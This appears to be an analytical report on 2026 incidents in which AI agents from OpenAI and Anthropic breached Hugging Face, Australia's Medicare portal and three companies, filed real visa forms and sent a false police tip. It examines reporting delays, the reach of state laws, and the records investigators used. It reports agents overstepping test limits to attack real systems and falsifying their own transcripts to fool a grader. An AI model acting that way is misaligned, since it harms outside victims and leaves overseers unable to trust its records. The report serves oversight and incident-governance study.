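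OpenAI couldn't have reported the break-in at Hugging Face by any of those dates because it hadn't happened yet. But it could have reported an earlier incident on 26 May, when agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, and it doesn't specify whether the internal team noticed the activity at the time. If the team did, OpenAI took 55 days to tell Hugging Face.

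OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It believes the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs its statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in UTC, which probably explains why other accounts give that date, and why one of them gives 84 days rather than 83 between the breach and OpenAI's notice.

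OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the email until 2:12 p.m. the next day, 35 and a half hours later. Staff started checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5:26 p.m. that day and took the portal offline half an hour later.

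The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, and SBS News reported it the same day in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, complained that OpenAI's report wasn't timely, wasn't complete and hadn't gone to the right place, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites Australia's ABC. The complaint about completeness seems the weakest of the three, because the email described what the agent had read and the test file it had created, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

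On 18 September, a government brief stated there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records. Services Australia was still searching its logs that day to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. The statement was accurate but would have been more useful if it had mentioned the unfinished search.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Much less information is available about the break-ins at three companies, which CNA reports happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, and the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least 91 days passed between the earliest test and public disclosure. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, so it probably found the breaches that month. This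 report has no dates for when Anthropic told the victims or any government.

The visa forms came to light in a later stage of the same review. A test model was supposed to fill in a practice form but submitted the real one. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative American outlet PJ Media, dates 19 of the forms to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all 20 to 2026. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, so the August forms had gone unreported for more than 13 months by PJ Media's dates, or one to two months by HuffPost Greece's.

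If PJ Media is right about the year, a developer that deleted its transcripts after 180 days could not have found the August forms.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is the only one of Anthropic's cases with a complete set of dates. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media.

### The dates and the delays

The first table uses Australian dates for Medicare and includes the police tip for comparison. If the victim is a public body, telling the victim also counts as telling a government.

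| Case | Event | Developer's detection | Source identified | Victim told | Government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; related warning signs from late May | 20 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face: on or before 16 July. By OpenAI: unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |
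| Three companies | April onwards | Unknown; probably July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Visa forms | August 2025 or 2026; May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 8 October | 8 October | By 9 October |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | By 9 October |

The second table shows the time from discovery to the victim's notice. The times are in calendar days, except for Hugging Face, for which OpenAI gives the time of the alert but only the date of the notice.

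| Notice | Time taken | 24-hour window | 72-hour window | 15-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from the 19 July alert | 12 to 36 hours | Between 12 hours early and 12 hours late | 36 to 60 hours early | About 14 days early |
| Medicare portal | At least 29 days | At least 28 days late | At least 26 days late | At least 14 days late |
| Three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
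| Visa forms | Unknown | On time only if found on or after 7 October | On time only if found on or after 5 October | On time only if found on or after 23 September |
| Police tip | 9 days | 8 days late | 6 days late | 6 days early |

If OpenAI had told Hugging Face as soon as it linked the credentials to its agents, even a 24-hour deadline starting then would have made no difference. For Medicare, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to 15 August.

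A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long discovery takes. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 83 days after the agent entered the portal, taking up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. In the Philadelphia case, discovery took 72 days and reporting took nine. Searching transcripts sooner would have saved more time in both cases than any reporting deadline.

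By mid-September, OpenAI had announced its own schedule for publishing incidents: six business days if they were ready for disclosure and 12 if they needed a minor investigation. An Australian official quoted the schedule in an email on 18 September while trying to find out whether OpenAI would go public first. The schedule covers publication, not notice to victims, and the company can influence the date by deciding when an incident is "ready".

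### Whether the state laws covered the Hugging Face breach

In their July commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the breach under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four categories in the laws' shared definition require actual harm, and the breach hurt nobody. The fourth, which covers deception by a model, applies only if all of its elements are present.

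One requirement is that the model used deception against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the incident met this requirement, because the agents may just have used every available means to solve their task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills but hadn't designed the test to produce an attack on a real company, so this requirement was arguably met.

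Finally, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far less than the deaths or billion-dollar losses in the statutes.

Evidence published in August strengthens the case on deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts and sometimes succeeded. They were trying to fool the program they thought would grade them, so OpenAI could still argue that the agents hadn't deceived it about its controls. The evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack also makes the risk look greater than it did in July, but probably not enough to settle the legal question.

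If California's law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The state can withhold such reports from the public, so the lack of a published one doesn't show that OpenAI never filed.

Axios' *Scoop* also found that the state laws didn't cover the breach, and contrasted them with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether the Act covers the breach, because its duties apply to models on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, in a version with fewer safeguards.

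### When the victim has the duty to report

Most cyber incident laws require the organisation whose systems were harmed to report the incident. In the July incident, that organisation was Hugging Face, which went to the police without knowing whose model had attacked it. In the Medicare case, it was Services Australia, which apparently learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. A deadline that starts when the victim learns of a breach was no help to Services Australia for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of them.

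The agency's own deadline would have depended on which event started the clock. Australia's critical infrastructure law, which may not cover the portal, allows 72 hours to report most incidents. If that period began when the agency read the email, it would have ended at 2:12 p.m. on 14 September, about 27 hours before the agency told the Signals Directorate. If it began with the confirmation on 15 September, the agency reported the same day. The internal brief stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. A government task force is checking whether OpenAI broke Australian law. The Insider reports that officials thought this unlikely.

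The visa forms fall outside most of these laws because there was no breach for a victim to report. The State Department's systems worked normally, and nobody gained access to them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the episode looks like a "control incident" under the voluntary federal practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, after all these incidents had become public. Those practices apply even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

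On 19 July, OpenAI's agents also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of the company's own storage services. Under CIRCIA's proposed rule, damage to its own systems might have required OpenAI to report, though it could have disputed whether its test agents had acted without authority.

If the rule had been in force and its 72 hours had started with the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems. CISA might still not have warned anyone, since OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

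All four cases are outward breaches, so they are a much better test of the rules for outward breaches than of the rules for stolen weights. In a weight theft, the training site would be the victim, and ordinary cyber laws would apply to it more directly. The theft would also be easier to keep quiet, because the developer might be the only company that knew about it, whereas Hugging Face could discover and announce the July attack on its own.

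### What the August investigators had to work with

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis it would have expected to take days. A company facing a 24-hour deadline should therefore test its analysis tools on real attack data beforehand.

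OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August. Its investigators had alerts from their monitoring tool, the storage they had preserved on 5 July from the compromised service, and copies of the files the agents had kept on an outside service. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked the main findings.

The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, released their own 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they received were from 7 July or later.

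Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on two sets of records. The first was a copy of the storage area the agents had used as a message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but included only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

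Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' test machines reset. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI had retrieved.

At least 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better forgeries. If the monitoring system had stored its own record of each command where agents couldn't reach it, the investigators could have checked the transcripts against that record.

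Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators couldn't read everything themselves and gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They acknowledge that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, an overlap that the October practices advise against.

The independent analysis didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process, and Wijk and colleagues didn't see the company's report before publication. The dates on which OpenAI noticed each warning sign therefore come largely from its own account. Those dates matter more for judging a deadline than anything the agents wrote to one another. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted OpenAI to give neutral investigators the kind of access and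 editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more transcripts when they asked, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

The investigators also could not be certain that the message board was intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages before 13 July, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. If OpenAI had kept a tamper-evident log of changes to that storage and anchored it with an outside party, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the log.
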